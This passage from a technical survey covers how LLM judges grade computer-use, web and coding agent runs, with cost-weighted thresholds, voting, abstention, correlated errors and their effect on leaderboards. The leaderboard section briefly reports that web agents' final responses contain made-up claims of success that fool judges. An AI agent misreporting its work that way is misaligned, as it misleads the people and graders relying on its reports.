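VeriCUA had the lowest false-success rate on all three benchmarks. It also had the highest recall on AndroidWorld, but its recall on the other two was lower than the script's. On those two, its J was only 0.04 to 0.05 higher than the script's, so most of the difference between them comes from VeriCUA being stricter. On ScienceBoard, about 13 of its 16 false failures were successes it left undecided, and only about three were successes it rejected outright.

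Some of VeriCUA's remaining false successes may be correct verdicts, because the labels come from the benchmarks' own checkers, which can be wrong. Sun and colleagues report that OSWorld's checker was wrong about roughly 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false successes on that benchmark. Correcting those labels would lower VeriCUA's false-success rate there from 14% to about 5%. The other two judges probably passed some of the same runs, so their rates would fall as well.

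## Thresholds, voting and abstention

A developer can also adjust a judge's balance of errors without changing its model, prompt or evidence. If the judge gives each run a score, the developer can move the threshold for a pass. With several judges, the developer can choose how many must agree, and can leave a run undecided when too few do.

### What each error costs

Let p be the probability that a run succeeded, c_FP the cost of a false success and c_FN the cost of a false failure. Passing the run is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Rejecting it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Passing is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to:

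pass if p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on how harmful a false success is relative to a false failure. If they are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a false success is four times as harmful, the threshold is 0.8. False failures may do more harm when a judge decides whether an agent should retry a task, and if they are four times as harmful, the threshold is 0.2. Experiments are needed to determine which error does more harm in training.

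*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) credits medical papers from 1959 and 1980 with the point that the same probability of disease can justify opposite actions. But *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that language models without special training fail at simple decisions of this kind. It therefore seems safer to ask a judge for a probability and apply the threshold outside the model than to describe the costs in its prompt.

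The rule also applies to judges that only pass or fail a run. When the judge in the running example passes a run by the weak agent, the run has a 47% chance of having succeeded, which is below the 80% threshold. If a false success counts four times as much as a false failure, following the judge's verdicts on 1,000 of this agent's runs gives a weighted error total of 90 × 4 + 20 = 380, while rejecting every run gives 100. For the agent that succeeds half the time, a passed run has an 89% chance of having succeeded, so the verdicts are worth following.

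### ROC and precision–recall curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a judge's recall against its false-success rate at every threshold. At the strictest threshold, the judge passes nothing and both rates are 0. As the threshold falls, both rise until the judge passes everything and both are 1. A judge that guesses at random follows the diagonal, and Youden's J is the height of the curve above that diagonal. The area under the curve is the AUROC used earlier.

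Lowering the threshold a little is worthwhile as long as the gain in recall, divided by the rise in the false-success rate, is greater than:

(c_FP / c_FN) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

At four to one, this is 36 for the weak agent and 4 for the stronger one. Compared with rejecting everything, the running judge raises recall by 0.80 and the false-success rate by 0.10, a ratio of 8. That exceeds the 4 needed for the stronger agent but not the 36 needed for the weak one, which agrees with the cost totals.

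A precision–recall curve is more useful than an ROC curve for filtering training data because it shows how many good runs a developer must discard to get a cleaner set. Unlike the ROC curve, it falls when success becomes rarer, even if the judge scores successes and failures as before.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes two judges compared at their default thresholds as "two arbitrary points on two different curves". Subramanian's web-agent re-test has good examples of this because every judge in it returned a probability. Subramanian also raised the threshold of the small decision model Kev-4B until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall. Jev 1.14 is a commercial decision model.

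| Judge | Threshold | Successes passed (of 92) | Failures passed (of 200) | Cost at 4 to 1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.5 | 81 | 43 | 183 | 0.887 |
| Kev-4B | Raised | 27 | 6 | 89 | 0.887 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.5 | 49 | 7 | 71 | 0.895 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 0.5 | 60 | 14 | 88 | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.5 | 50 | 6 | 66 | 0.933 |

Rejecting all 292 runs would give a total error penalty of 92. Kev-4B incurs twice that penalty at the default threshold and is barely better than no judge at the higher one.

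Kev-4B and Jev have almost the same AUROC, but at thresholds where each passes six or seven failures, Jev passes nearly twice as many successes. AUROC covers all thresholds, including those unsuitable for a strict filter. Recall at a fixed low false-success rate is a better guide for strict filtering, though any such figure is rough with 92 successes.

Developers who can't quantify the harm from each type of error can cap one error rate and accept whatever the other turns out to be. *E-valuator* (2025) does this for judges that score an agent's steps by limiting the probability that the system flags a successful run as a failure.

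### Probabilities at a different base rate

The cost rule works only if the judge's scores are calibrated, so that they can be read as probabilities of success. For example, about 80% of the runs scored at 0.8 should have succeeded. A judge can be calibrated for one agent but not another, even if it reads both agents' runs equally well.

Suppose a judge is calibrated on a test set in which half the runs succeeded. A score of 0.8 there means odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence in the run has multiplied even odds by four. The weak agent's odds start at 1 to 9. The same evidence takes them to 4 to 9, or 31%, and a developer who kept the threshold at 0.8 would be passing some runs that fail more than two thirds of the time. The correction is:

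new odds = old odds × (odds of success at the new base rate / odds at the old one)

For a run by the weak agent to have an 80% probability of success, the evidence has to multiply the agent's odds of success by 36. This corresponds to a score of 36/37, or about 0.97, on the judge's original scale. The correction assumes that the two agents' successes have the same distribution of scores, and that their failures do too. If they don't, the developer has to label runs from the new agent and recalibrate.

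Subramanian measured calibration on a different task, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the judge's stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occurred. It was 0.019 for Jev and 0.075 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, although GPT-5.6 ranked the agent runs slightly better. Each answer in the two-answer comparisons appeared in both positions, so the base rate was exactly one half. Jev's low error therefore does not guarantee that its probabilities are right for an agent that rarely succeeds.

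### Which scores can carry a threshold

Many judges give no useful score. Wang and colleagues asked their simple baseline to rate its confidence in each verdict as high, medium or low. With every model, it rated 95% to 100% of verdicts "high" and none "low", so a confidence threshold could separate very few of them.

Adjusting the threshold worked better for A3 essential states, a judge that splits a task into subgoals. By default, it passes a run only if it finds every subgoal met. The fraction of subgoals met, used as a score, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, depending on the model. With GPT-5-mini, lowering the requirement from all subgoals to 80% raised accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2% and recall from 63.8% to 77.4%, but lowered precision from 92.3% to 85.6%.

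The lower threshold passed about 67 more successes and 38 more failures. It is therefore better only if a false success is less than about 1.8 times (67/38) as bad as a false failure. If a false success is four times as bad, the stricter default is better despite its lower accuracy. The 80% here is the share of subgoals confirmed, which is unrelated to the 0.8 in the cost rule. A run with four of five subgoals confirmed doesn't have an 80% chance of having succeeded. The score is also coarse, so on a task with three subgoals, requiring 80% means requiring all three.

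Asking judges for a number may work better than asking for a word. The generative judges in Subramanian's re-test stated a probability of success, and their AUROC ranged from 0.874 to 0.933, though they were also newer models. The scale also matters. In another test in that study, judges scored 16 answers to each question. On a scale of 1 to 6, Opus 5.5 gave its top score to about ten of the 16 answers on average, and its top-ranked answer was correct for 67% of questions. On a scale of 1 to 100, it gave its top score to about two answers, and its top-ranked answer was correct for 91% of questions.

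### Three independent votes

Several judges that only pass or fail a run can also produce a score, which is the number of votes to pass. If three copies of the judge in the running example make independent errors, all three pass a successful run with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a failed run with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If a run needs only two of the three votes to pass, the recall is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896, and the false-success rate is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

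| Rule | Recall | False-success rate | Precision at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.80 | 0.100 | 47% |
| At least one of three passes | 0.99 | 0.271 | 29% |
| At least two of three pass | 0.90 | 0.028 | 78% |
| All three pass | 0.51 | 0.001 | 98% |

Requiring all judges to agree that a run succeeded reduces false successes but increases false failures, much as raising a single judge's threshold does. A majority vote can reduce both errors, but only if the judges make their mistakes on different runs. Adjusting a single judge's threshold cannot reduce both.

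### Judges that make the same mistakes

Running one judge several times falls far short of this. Wang and colleagues ran their baseline judge three times on the same 100 agent runs, and the verdict changed on only six with GPT-5-mini and four with Gemini 3 Flash.

Different judging methods on the same model also share mistakes. When run on GPT-5-mini, at least four of the five older methods misjudged each of 30 successes and 18 failures. If the methods had erred independently at the same rates, the expected numbers would be about three successes and fewer than one failure.

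The researchers also counted votes across all six methods, leaving out runs with a missing verdict. The counts here are approximate because they scale the published precision and recall to all 931 runs, including those left out.

| Rule, with GPT-5-mini | Precision | Recall | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline alone | 88.3% | 95.1% | 62 | 24 |
| At least 3 of 6 pass | 90.0% | 93.3% | 51 | 33 |
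| At least 4 of 6 pass | 92.6% | 84.1% | 33 | 78 |
| At least 5 of 6 pass | 95.1% | 67.4% | 17 | 160 |

If the methods' errors had been independent, the three-vote rule would have produced about eight false successes and five false failures. It actually made about as many errors as the simple baseline alone, and the six methods together use roughly 17 times as many tokens.

Voting is more useful to a developer who wants a strict judge. Four votes gave about 33 false successes and 78 false failures. The strict single judge that sees only the last screen made about as many false successes (32) but 187 false failures. But the 95.1% precision at five votes comes from a set in which 53% of runs succeeded. If only 10% had succeeded, the same error rates would give a precision of about 66%, far below the 98% in the independent calculation.

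Nor does voting make a lenient model strict. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, five votes still left about 64 false successes, more than GPT-5-mini made with three.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and on similar language tasks. On the main dataset the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

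effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

However many such judges vote, the result can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel was no better than its best member.

These aren't agent runs, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which human annotators disagree. When annotators are almost evenly split, nine models that all choose the less popular answer count as nine shared errors, so the correlation may be lower on tasks with clearer answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that judges agree with one another more than with the labels, but similarly cautions that noisy labels could produce this pattern.

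*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for labelling product attributes in online shops, where 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In that study, the panel did outperform each individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family adds more than another prompt for an existing judge.

*Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) similarly found, in an earlier experiment on models that score chatbot answers and summaries, that groups of scoring models were harder to exploit when each member had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in their final training. But even the separately pretrained models shared weaknesses, such as giving high scores to long answers that didn't address the question.

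### Abstaining when judges disagree

A vote has to turn a split into a pass or a fail. The ensemble in *CUARewardBench* mentioned earlier, called the Unanimous Prompt Ensemble (October 2025), gives a verdict only when all its members agree. It combines three judges:

- Qwen2.5-VL-32B with a strict prompt, which also asks about redundant steps, the first error and what the agent should have done instead.
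- GLM-4.5V, a larger open-weight model, with the same strict prompt.
- GLM-4.5V with a more lenient prompt, which asks for a description of each screenshot and then a single verdict.

The ensemble's precision was 89.8%, and 93.3% of its rejections were correct (its negative predictive value). It left about 94 of the 272 runs (35%) undecided.

The lenient prompt is included because its rejections are more reliable. GLM-4.5V's rejections were correct 78% of the time under the strict prompt and 90% under the lenient one, because a lenient judge rejects only runs with obvious faults. The two strict judges alone agreed on 114 rejections, 18 of them wrong. The lenient judge disagreed with 24 of the 114, including 12 of the wrong ones, which reduced wrong rejections from 18 to 6.

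However, it did not reduce false successes. The two strict judges had both wrongly passed nine runs, and the lenient judge passed all nine too. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have wrongly passed only about one run.

Pairing two different models reduced false successes more than running the same model twice. Two runs of GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt agreed on 17 false successes, while GLM-4.5V and Qwen agreed on nine. All of these figures may be a little optimistic because the researchers designed the ensemble using results from the same 272 runs. They also hadn't tried the ensemble in training, and they warn that it might discard the most valuable examples.

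The undecided runs were much harder to judge. A simple majority of the same three judges was right on about 67% of them, compared with 92% of the runs on which all three agreed.

### Counting the undecided runs

The ensemble passed 79 successful runs and nine failed ones, and rejected six successful runs and 84 failed ones. It left 54 successful runs and 40 failed ones undecided. The results vary greatly depending on how those 94 undecided runs are counted. The last row assumes that people label them perfectly.

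| Undecided runs | Agreement | Precision | Recall | False-success rate | Judged success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 75% | 90% | 57% | 7% | 32% |
| Dropped | 92% | 90% | 93% | 10% | 49% |
| Labelled by people | 94% | 94% | 96% | 7% | 52% |

The true success rate was 51%. *CUARewardBench* uses another convention, counting every undecided run as a wrong answer, which gives an accuracy of 59.9%. It also reports a specificity (the share of failed runs that the judge rejects) of 63.2%. Subtracting that from one would give a false-success rate of 37%, but the ensemble passed only 7% of the failed runs.

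Counting undecided runs as failures suits a training filter, which would leave them out anyway. When used to measure an agent's success rate, it can cause a large error, whose size depends on the agent. With the same rates of passing, rejecting and abstaining, an agent with a true success rate of 10% would score 12% if undecided runs counted as failures and 17% if the developer dropped them. Counting them as failures is more accurate for this agent, but dropping them was more accurate on the original set.

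Dropping the runs a judge leaves undecided makes it look more accurate by removing the hardest cases. It can also distort a comparison between agents if one agent's runs are harder to check, because each agent is then scored on a different selection of tasks. Sun and colleagues count VeriCUA's abstentions as failures. They also report how many runs it decided and its accuracy on those runs, which avoids much of the confusion. On AndroidWorld, its accuracy was 95.1% on the runs it decided and 90.5% overall.

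Sending the undecided runs to people gives the best results in the table, but they have to read a third of the runs. A stronger model could grade some of these instead. Subramanian let a decision model compare pairs of answers and passed the uncertain cases to Opus 5.5. On one benchmark, this matched the accuracy of Opus alone while sending it 17% of the cases. On another, the threshold chosen on 78 labelled examples sent Opus no cases when Jev was the first judge, and accuracy stayed at 82%, whereas Opus alone would have reached 90.5%. Developers need to test a cutoff for abstaining on the runs where they will use it, just as they do a cutoff for passing.

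*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee for judges that check answers to questions. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it refers the case to a person. The method sets the cutoff so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a chosen limit. For agents that rarely succeed, a limit on the overall error rate isn't enough, because if only 10% of runs succeed, a judge could meet a 10% limit by rejecting every run. A developer who cares about false successes would need a separate limit on the share of passes that are wrong.

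Reviewers who see only the disagreements will also miss the mistakes that all the judges share. All 15 errors remaining in the table's last row are unanimous verdicts, so reviewers would have to check some of those too. *Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing long agent runs, does something similar when labelling the work of sub-agents. It sends labels with low stated confidence or low agreement to a second model for review, along with a random 5% by default. Five percent of the ensemble's 88 unanimous passes would be about four runs, so a developer would need to check a much larger share to estimate how many of the passes are wrong.

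## Effects on published success rates and agent rankings

The choice of judge affects leaderboard scores. Researchers can measure this effect by regrading runs that already have a score. Because the agent's work stays the same, any change in the score comes from the grader.

Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to re-score runs by Fara-7B and a GPT-5-based agent on web tasks from WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench.

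| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate, benchmark's own judge | Success rate, Universal Verifier | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 36.7 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 19.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 16.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 13.4 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 16.4 |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 22.6 |

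GPT-5 stays ahead of Fara-7B on all three benchmarks, but the size of its lead depends on the judge. On WebVoyager, the lead grows from 16 points to 33 when the Universal Verifier replaces the benchmark's own judge. On WebTailBench, the same change shrinks it from 23 points to 17.

The differences in the last column overstate inflation, because the Universal Verifier wrongly rejected 31–32% of the successes in its two labelled sets. On the internal set, which comes from Fara-7B's WebTailBench runs, experts passed 58% of runs and the verifier passed about 40%. If its error rates were the same across all of WebTailBench, the 23.2% success rate it gave Fara-7B would correspond to a true rate of about 33%. The verifier's false failures would then explain about 10 points of the 16-point difference between the two judges.

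Those error rates can't hold everywhere. The Universal Verifier passed 71% of GPT-5's runs on WebVoyager, but a judge that rejects 32% of successes could pass at most 68% of runs, even if every run succeeded.

The 106 externally labeled runs allow a more direct comparison because they are Fara-7B runs on Online-Mind2Web, which uses WebJudge as its own judge. The published error rates imply that WebJudge passed about 48% of these runs and the Universal Verifier passed 14–18%. The annotators passed about 28% before they saw the verifier's verdicts and 16% afterwards. Measured against the earlier labels, WebJudge's rate was about 20 points too high and the verifier's was 10 to 14 points too low. If the later labels are used instead, nearly all of the gap between the two judges comes from WebJudge passing too many runs. These runs may not be typical of the benchmark, since WebJudge passed only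 32% of the full set.

Judges can also produce similar success rates while disagreeing about many individual runs. Rosset and colleagues calculated another success rate from the verifier's rubric scores, which rate the quality of the agent's work. For Fara-7B on WebTailBench, this rate was 39.6%, the same as the benchmark's own judge gave. The two sets of verdicts still differed on 24% of the runs, about 70 in each direction.

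### A reversed ranking on WebArena

Re-scoring can also change which agent comes out ahead. Lù and colleagues compared success rates by agent when they collected their expert labels. *An Illusion of Progress?* adds rates from WebJudge for the same runs. These are the results on WebArena, where each agent made 76 to 78 runs:

| Grader | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
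| Experts | 55.1% | 42.3% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o judge | 64.1% | 50.0% | 52.6% | 27.6% |
| Rule-based checker | 30.8% | 25.6% | 29.5% | 18.4% |
| WebJudge on GPT-4o | 52.6% | 46.2% | 44.9% | 30.3% |
| WebJudge on o4-mini | 33.3% | 32.1% | 29.5% | 14.5% |

The experts rated GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, but the GPT-4o judge and the rule-based checker both ranked Qwen higher. The judge was too lenient overall, raising Qwen's total from the experts' 26 successes to 41 and GPT-4o's from 33 to 39. The checker was too strict overall, lowering the experts' totals to 23 for Qwen and 20 for GPT-4o.

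The grading errors affected the two agents unequally, and a few runs were enough to reverse their ranking. An equal bias for both would have left the order unchanged. The experts' nine-point gap comes from seven runs, too few to show that GPT-4o is the better agent in general. But the graders judged the same runs, so chance in the choice of tasks can't explain why they disagree about which agent completed more.

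The checker also misranked agents on other benchmarks. On VisualWebArena, experts ranked GPT-4o first with a 35.9% success rate and Claude second with 28.3%, while the checker ranked Claude first. On WorkArena++, experts gave Claude and GPT-4o success rates of 18.4% each and Qwen 13.8%. The checker ranked Qwen first with 11.5% and gave GPT-4o 4.6%.

### Online-Mind2Web and the 90% claims

In early 2025, some developers reported success rates close to 90% on the WebVoyager benchmark. *An Illusion of Progress?* tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people grade every run. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. One of them was Browser Use, whose reported WebVoyager score of about 90% came from that benchmark's automatic judge.

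This comparison changed the tasks as well as the grader. A simple agent that searched Google and opened one result could complete 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. The re-scored runs from Rosset and colleagues help separate the two effects. Under the benchmarks' own judges, Fara-7B's success rate fell by 42 points from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web. With the Universal Verifier grading both, it fell by 22. For GPT-5, the drops were 29 and 22 points. Harder tasks therefore seem to explain about half of Fara-7B's drop and most of GPT-5's. They may explain more, because the verifier's false failures would make the drops it measures look smaller.

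The paper also reports that most of the newer agents underperformed SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. SeeAct completed only two to eight more tasks than the three agents ranked just below it, so the results show no clear improvement by those agents but don't establish that they were worse.

On these runs, WebJudge overestimated the success rates of all six agents when it used GPT-4o, by an average of 7.8 points, and underestimated all six when it used o4-mini, by an average of 3.8 points. Both versions kept the top two agents in the right order but changed the order of the other four.

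### How the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard works now

Ohio State University's NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, keeps separate leaderboards for automatic and human grading. It requires WebJudge to use o4-mini. It tells developers to leave out the agent's final response, because made-up claims in these responses cause many false successes. The group publishes the human verdict for each task so others can check them.

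Careerflow, an outside company, now does the human grading. According to its *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, a submission needs both a WebJudge score and a human evaluation, and the human score is primary. Developers pay $3,500 for the review of all 300 runs, although Careerflow says it has no stake in the result.

The two highest scores that Careerflow lists are 97.7% and 97.3%, a difference of one task. These scores are not directly comparable with Operator's 61.3%, because the OSU NLP Group replaced 36 of the 300 tasks in November 2025. But those tasks are only 12% of the benchmark, so replacing them can't explain most of the rise.

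An automatic judge is likely to understate the success rate of a very strong agent. Human graders passed 184 of Operator's 300 runs, and WebJudge on o4-mini passed 175. They disagreed on 49 runs, which implies that WebJudge made 29 false failures and 20 false successes. With the same error rates, an agent that completed 97% of its tasks would score only about 82%.

Human and automatic scores can also rank current agents differently. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, an independent list of published scores, cautions that submissions use different kinds of graders, which can give the same agent different scores. Steel.dev includes these results from Yutori, the company that makes the Navigator agent:

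| Agent | Human grading | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Claude 4.5 ranks last of the four agents by human grading but second by WebJudge. WebJudge underestimated the other three agents' success rates by 12 to 14 points and overestimated Claude 4.5's by about four. Yutori has an interest in the results, but its own agent ranks first under both human grading and WebJudge.

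### Which metrics predict a correct ranking

Wang and colleagues used the 30 judges in MobileJudgeBench to study how a developer could identify a judge that ranks agents well. They treated each combination of the benchmark's four agent models and six task sets as a separate agent, for 24 in total. The agents' success rates, based on human grading, ranged from 14% to 89%.

For each judge, the researchers calculated the 24 success rates that its verdicts implied and compared them with the human rates. They measured the average error in the success rates and how well the judge preserved the agents' order. For the order, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They then calculated how closely each quality metric tracked the average error and the rank correlation across the 30 judges.

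| Metric | Correlation with correct ranking | Correlation with error in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | −0.79 |
| Recall | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.22 |

A negative number in the last column means that judges with higher values on the metric made smaller errors. F1, accuracy and balanced accuracy all predicted both results well, and the differences between them are too small to favour one. In this data 53% of runs succeeded, and the three metrics might differ more where the split is less even. Precision had no clear relationship with correct ranking (95% interval −0.23 to 0.30).

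Four of the judges show why:

| Judging method and model | Precision | Recall | Rank correlation with human order | Average error in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.1% | 66.9% | 0.69 | 14.8 |
| SPA-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 78.5% | 0.92 | 7.6 |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.3% | 98.2% | 0.92 | 17.3 |
| SPA-Bench, GPT-5-mini | 87.8% | 95.5% | 0.97 | 5.4 |

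The AndroidArena judge on Claude had one of the highest precisions of the 30 judges but ranked the agents least accurately. The SPA-Bench judge on Qwen had the lowest precision and the least accurate success rates, yet it ranked the agents well. A judge can therefore be useful for comparing agents even when it badly inflates their success rates.

### How a strict judge gets the order wrong

A judge with perfect precision can still rank agents in the wrong order, because precision doesn't count the successes that the judge rejects. Suppose agent A succeeds on 60 of 100 runs and agent B on 50. A strict judge that never passes a failure has 100% precision, but if it recognises 60% of A's successes and 80% of B's, it gives A 36 passes and B 40. A lenient judge that passes every success and 30% of each agent's failures has lower precision but ranks the agents correctly, with 72 passes for A and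 65 for B.

The gap between the AndroidArena judge on Claude and the SPA-Bench judge on Qwen is probably due in large part to error rates that vary from agent to agent. The two judges have almost identical balanced accuracies (79.8% and 79.0%), so if each made errors at the same rates for every agent, both would shrink the differences between agents' success rates by about the same amount.

A very strict judge can also fail to rank agents correctly because it passes so few runs. On WorkArena++, WebJudge with o4-mini had a precision of 90%, but the published rates in *An Illusion of Progress?* imply that it passed only ten of 348 runs. Experts counted 16 successes each for Claude and GPT-4o, 12 for Qwen and eight for Llama. WebJudge passed three runs each for Claude, GPT-4o and Qwen and one for Llama, so Qwen tied with Claude and GPT-4o.

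### Limits of the mobile ranking test

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured judges' quality and their ability to rank agents on the same 931 runs. The two are therefore partly related by arithmetic, because a judge that matches every human label will also reproduce every agent's success rate, and one that matches nearly all of them will come close. The test shows which metrics summarise a judge's ranking ability on known runs, but not whether a high F1 on one set of agents predicts a good ranking of new ones.

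The researchers checked whether a judge's accuracy carries over to new tasks by choosing the most accurate judge on five of the six task sets and testing it on the sixth. The chosen judge ranked between first and ninth out of 30, and its accuracy averaged 2.2 points below the best judge's. This is encouraging, but the same four agent models produced the runs in all six sets, and the check did not measure agent rankings.

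The 24-way ranking also differs from a real leaderboard because it compares models on different tasks, such as one model on AndroidWorld with another on AndroidArena, while a leaderboard compares models on the same tasks. Success rates on a leaderboard are often much closer together than 14% and 89%, which makes the models harder to rank.

### When precision still matters

Precision still matters for filtering training data, where only the passed runs are used. WebJudge passed ten WorkArena++ runs, nine of which had succeeded, so they would make a clean but very small training set. They are nearly useless for a leaderboard, where the 43 successes that WebJudge missed also count.

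False successes may also harm a ranking despite the correlation of zero, because higher precision usually came with lower recall among these 30 judges, and the two effects offset each other. When recall stayed the same, higher precision helped. The judge from Lù and colleagues, running on Qwen, had a recall of 95.3% and a precision of 79.9%, and its success rates were off by 10.4 points on average. The SPA-Bench judge on GPT-5-mini had almost the same recall but a precision of 87.8%, and its average error was 5.4 points.

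Wang and colleagues suggest using balanced judges for leaderboards and judges with few false successes for training rewards. A developer who needs both could use one judge with two thresholds, but would have to check the leaderboard threshold on the benchmark being used. WebJudge on o4-mini was off by 3.8 points on Online-Mind2Web, but by 10.5 points on the web runs from Lù and colleagues, where it had the highest precision of any AI judge in the comparison.

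## Whether a judge's error rates depend on the agent

The earlier formula for the judged gap between two agents assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Statisticians call such errors non-differential. If the error rates differ between the agents, the errors are differential and can widen, hide or reverse the gap.

Li writes both effects in one formula for an old and a new version of an agent:

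judged gap = J(old) × true gap + change in recall × p + change in FPR × (1 − p)

Here p is the new version's true success rate. The first term is the true gap shrunk by a factor of J. The other two come from differences in the judge's error rates between the versions, and they can be large even when the true gap is zero. They therefore distort close comparisons most. If J is 0.70, a true gap of two points adds 1.4 points to the judged gap. A three-point rise in the false-success rate adds 1.5 points if the new version succeeds half the time.

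### Different tasks or different treatment

A judge can have different error rates for two agents just because the agents fail on different tasks. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 40% of failed booking tasks and 10% of failed search tasks, whichever agent did the work. Its false-success rate would be 34% for an agent with 80 failed bookings and 20 failed searches, but 16% for an agent with 20 failed bookings and 80 failed searches.

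Differences in a judge's error rates between tasks can even reverse a comparison of two versions of an agent. If the judge has the same error rates for both versions on each task, only the tasks that one version completes and the other doesn't contribute to the expected gap. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, a new version gains 20 and loses 10, a real improvement of ten points. If the judge's J is 0.4 on the gained tasks and 0.9 on the lost ones, the expected judged gap is (20 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.9) / 100, or −1 point. Li found that the judges of the *AgentRewardBench* runs had an average J of 0.55 on tasks where two agents' outcomes differed, which are the ones that determine the expected gap, and 0.67 on the rest.

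A judge can also treat two agents differently on the same task, for example by passing one agent's failed run and rejecting the other's. To detect this, Li groups runs that share a task and a reference label, then shuffles the judge's verdicts among the agents within each group. If the judge's errors depend only on the task and the outcome, the real verdicts should vary between agents about as much as the shuffled ones.

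### Thirty-five coding agents

Li's main dataset comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent writes a patch (a set of code changes) to fix a real issue in an open-source project. The project's tests determine whether the patch works. Li took 35 public submissions that all used the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent, with different models and settings. Li then had judges grade their patches for 250 issues. The agents resolved between 20% and 78% of the issues.

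The judges saw the project's name, the issue and the patch, but not the agent's trajectory or the test results. Li planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts partway through, so the main analysis covers the other three.

| Judge | Mean false-success rate | Range across the 35 agents | Median false-failure rate | Correlation of false-success rate with agent's resolve rate | Same correlation, within tasks |
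|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.9% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.6% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 36.7% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The false-success rates are high on average and vary widely between agents. The same judge could reject nearly all of one agent's failed patches and pass most of another's. The agents with high false-success rates were mostly those that resolved the most issues (fifth column). The last column compares each agent only with others that failed on the same issue, and the pattern is nearly as strong. In that comparison, the judges passed failed patches 21 to 26 percentage points more often for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half.

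For each judge, none of 9,999 shuffles produced as much variation between agents as the real verdicts did. The judges also recognised stronger agents' successes more often, but not by enough to offset the extra false successes, and within tasks J fell as agents improved.

After seeing these results, Li ran a follow-up on eight submissions labelled OpenHands, a different coding-agent program. The average within-task correlation was 0.94, and a random ordering of the eight agents would produce a pattern that strong about 1 time in 10,000. This shows that the pattern isn't specific to mini-SWE-agent, but the follow-up used the same judges, prompt and 250 issues, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for other tasks.

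### Comparing one version with the next

Before collecting the verdicts, Li also chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as the same agent program running GPT-5 and then GPT-5.1. The project tests showed a clear improvement in nine pairs, meaning the 95% interval excluded zero, and no clear change in the other 11. With three judges, this gives 60 judged comparisons.

The differential part of the error was statistically detectable in 32 of the 60, whereas with simulated judges that had no agent-specific error it would be detected in about one in a hundred. It mostly favoured the newer version. Li's published averages imply a mean improvement of about six points when measured by the tests and about nine when measured by the judges. The judges separated good patches from bad ones so poorly that non-differential errors would have shrunk the improvement to about two points, but the differential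 error more than made up for this.

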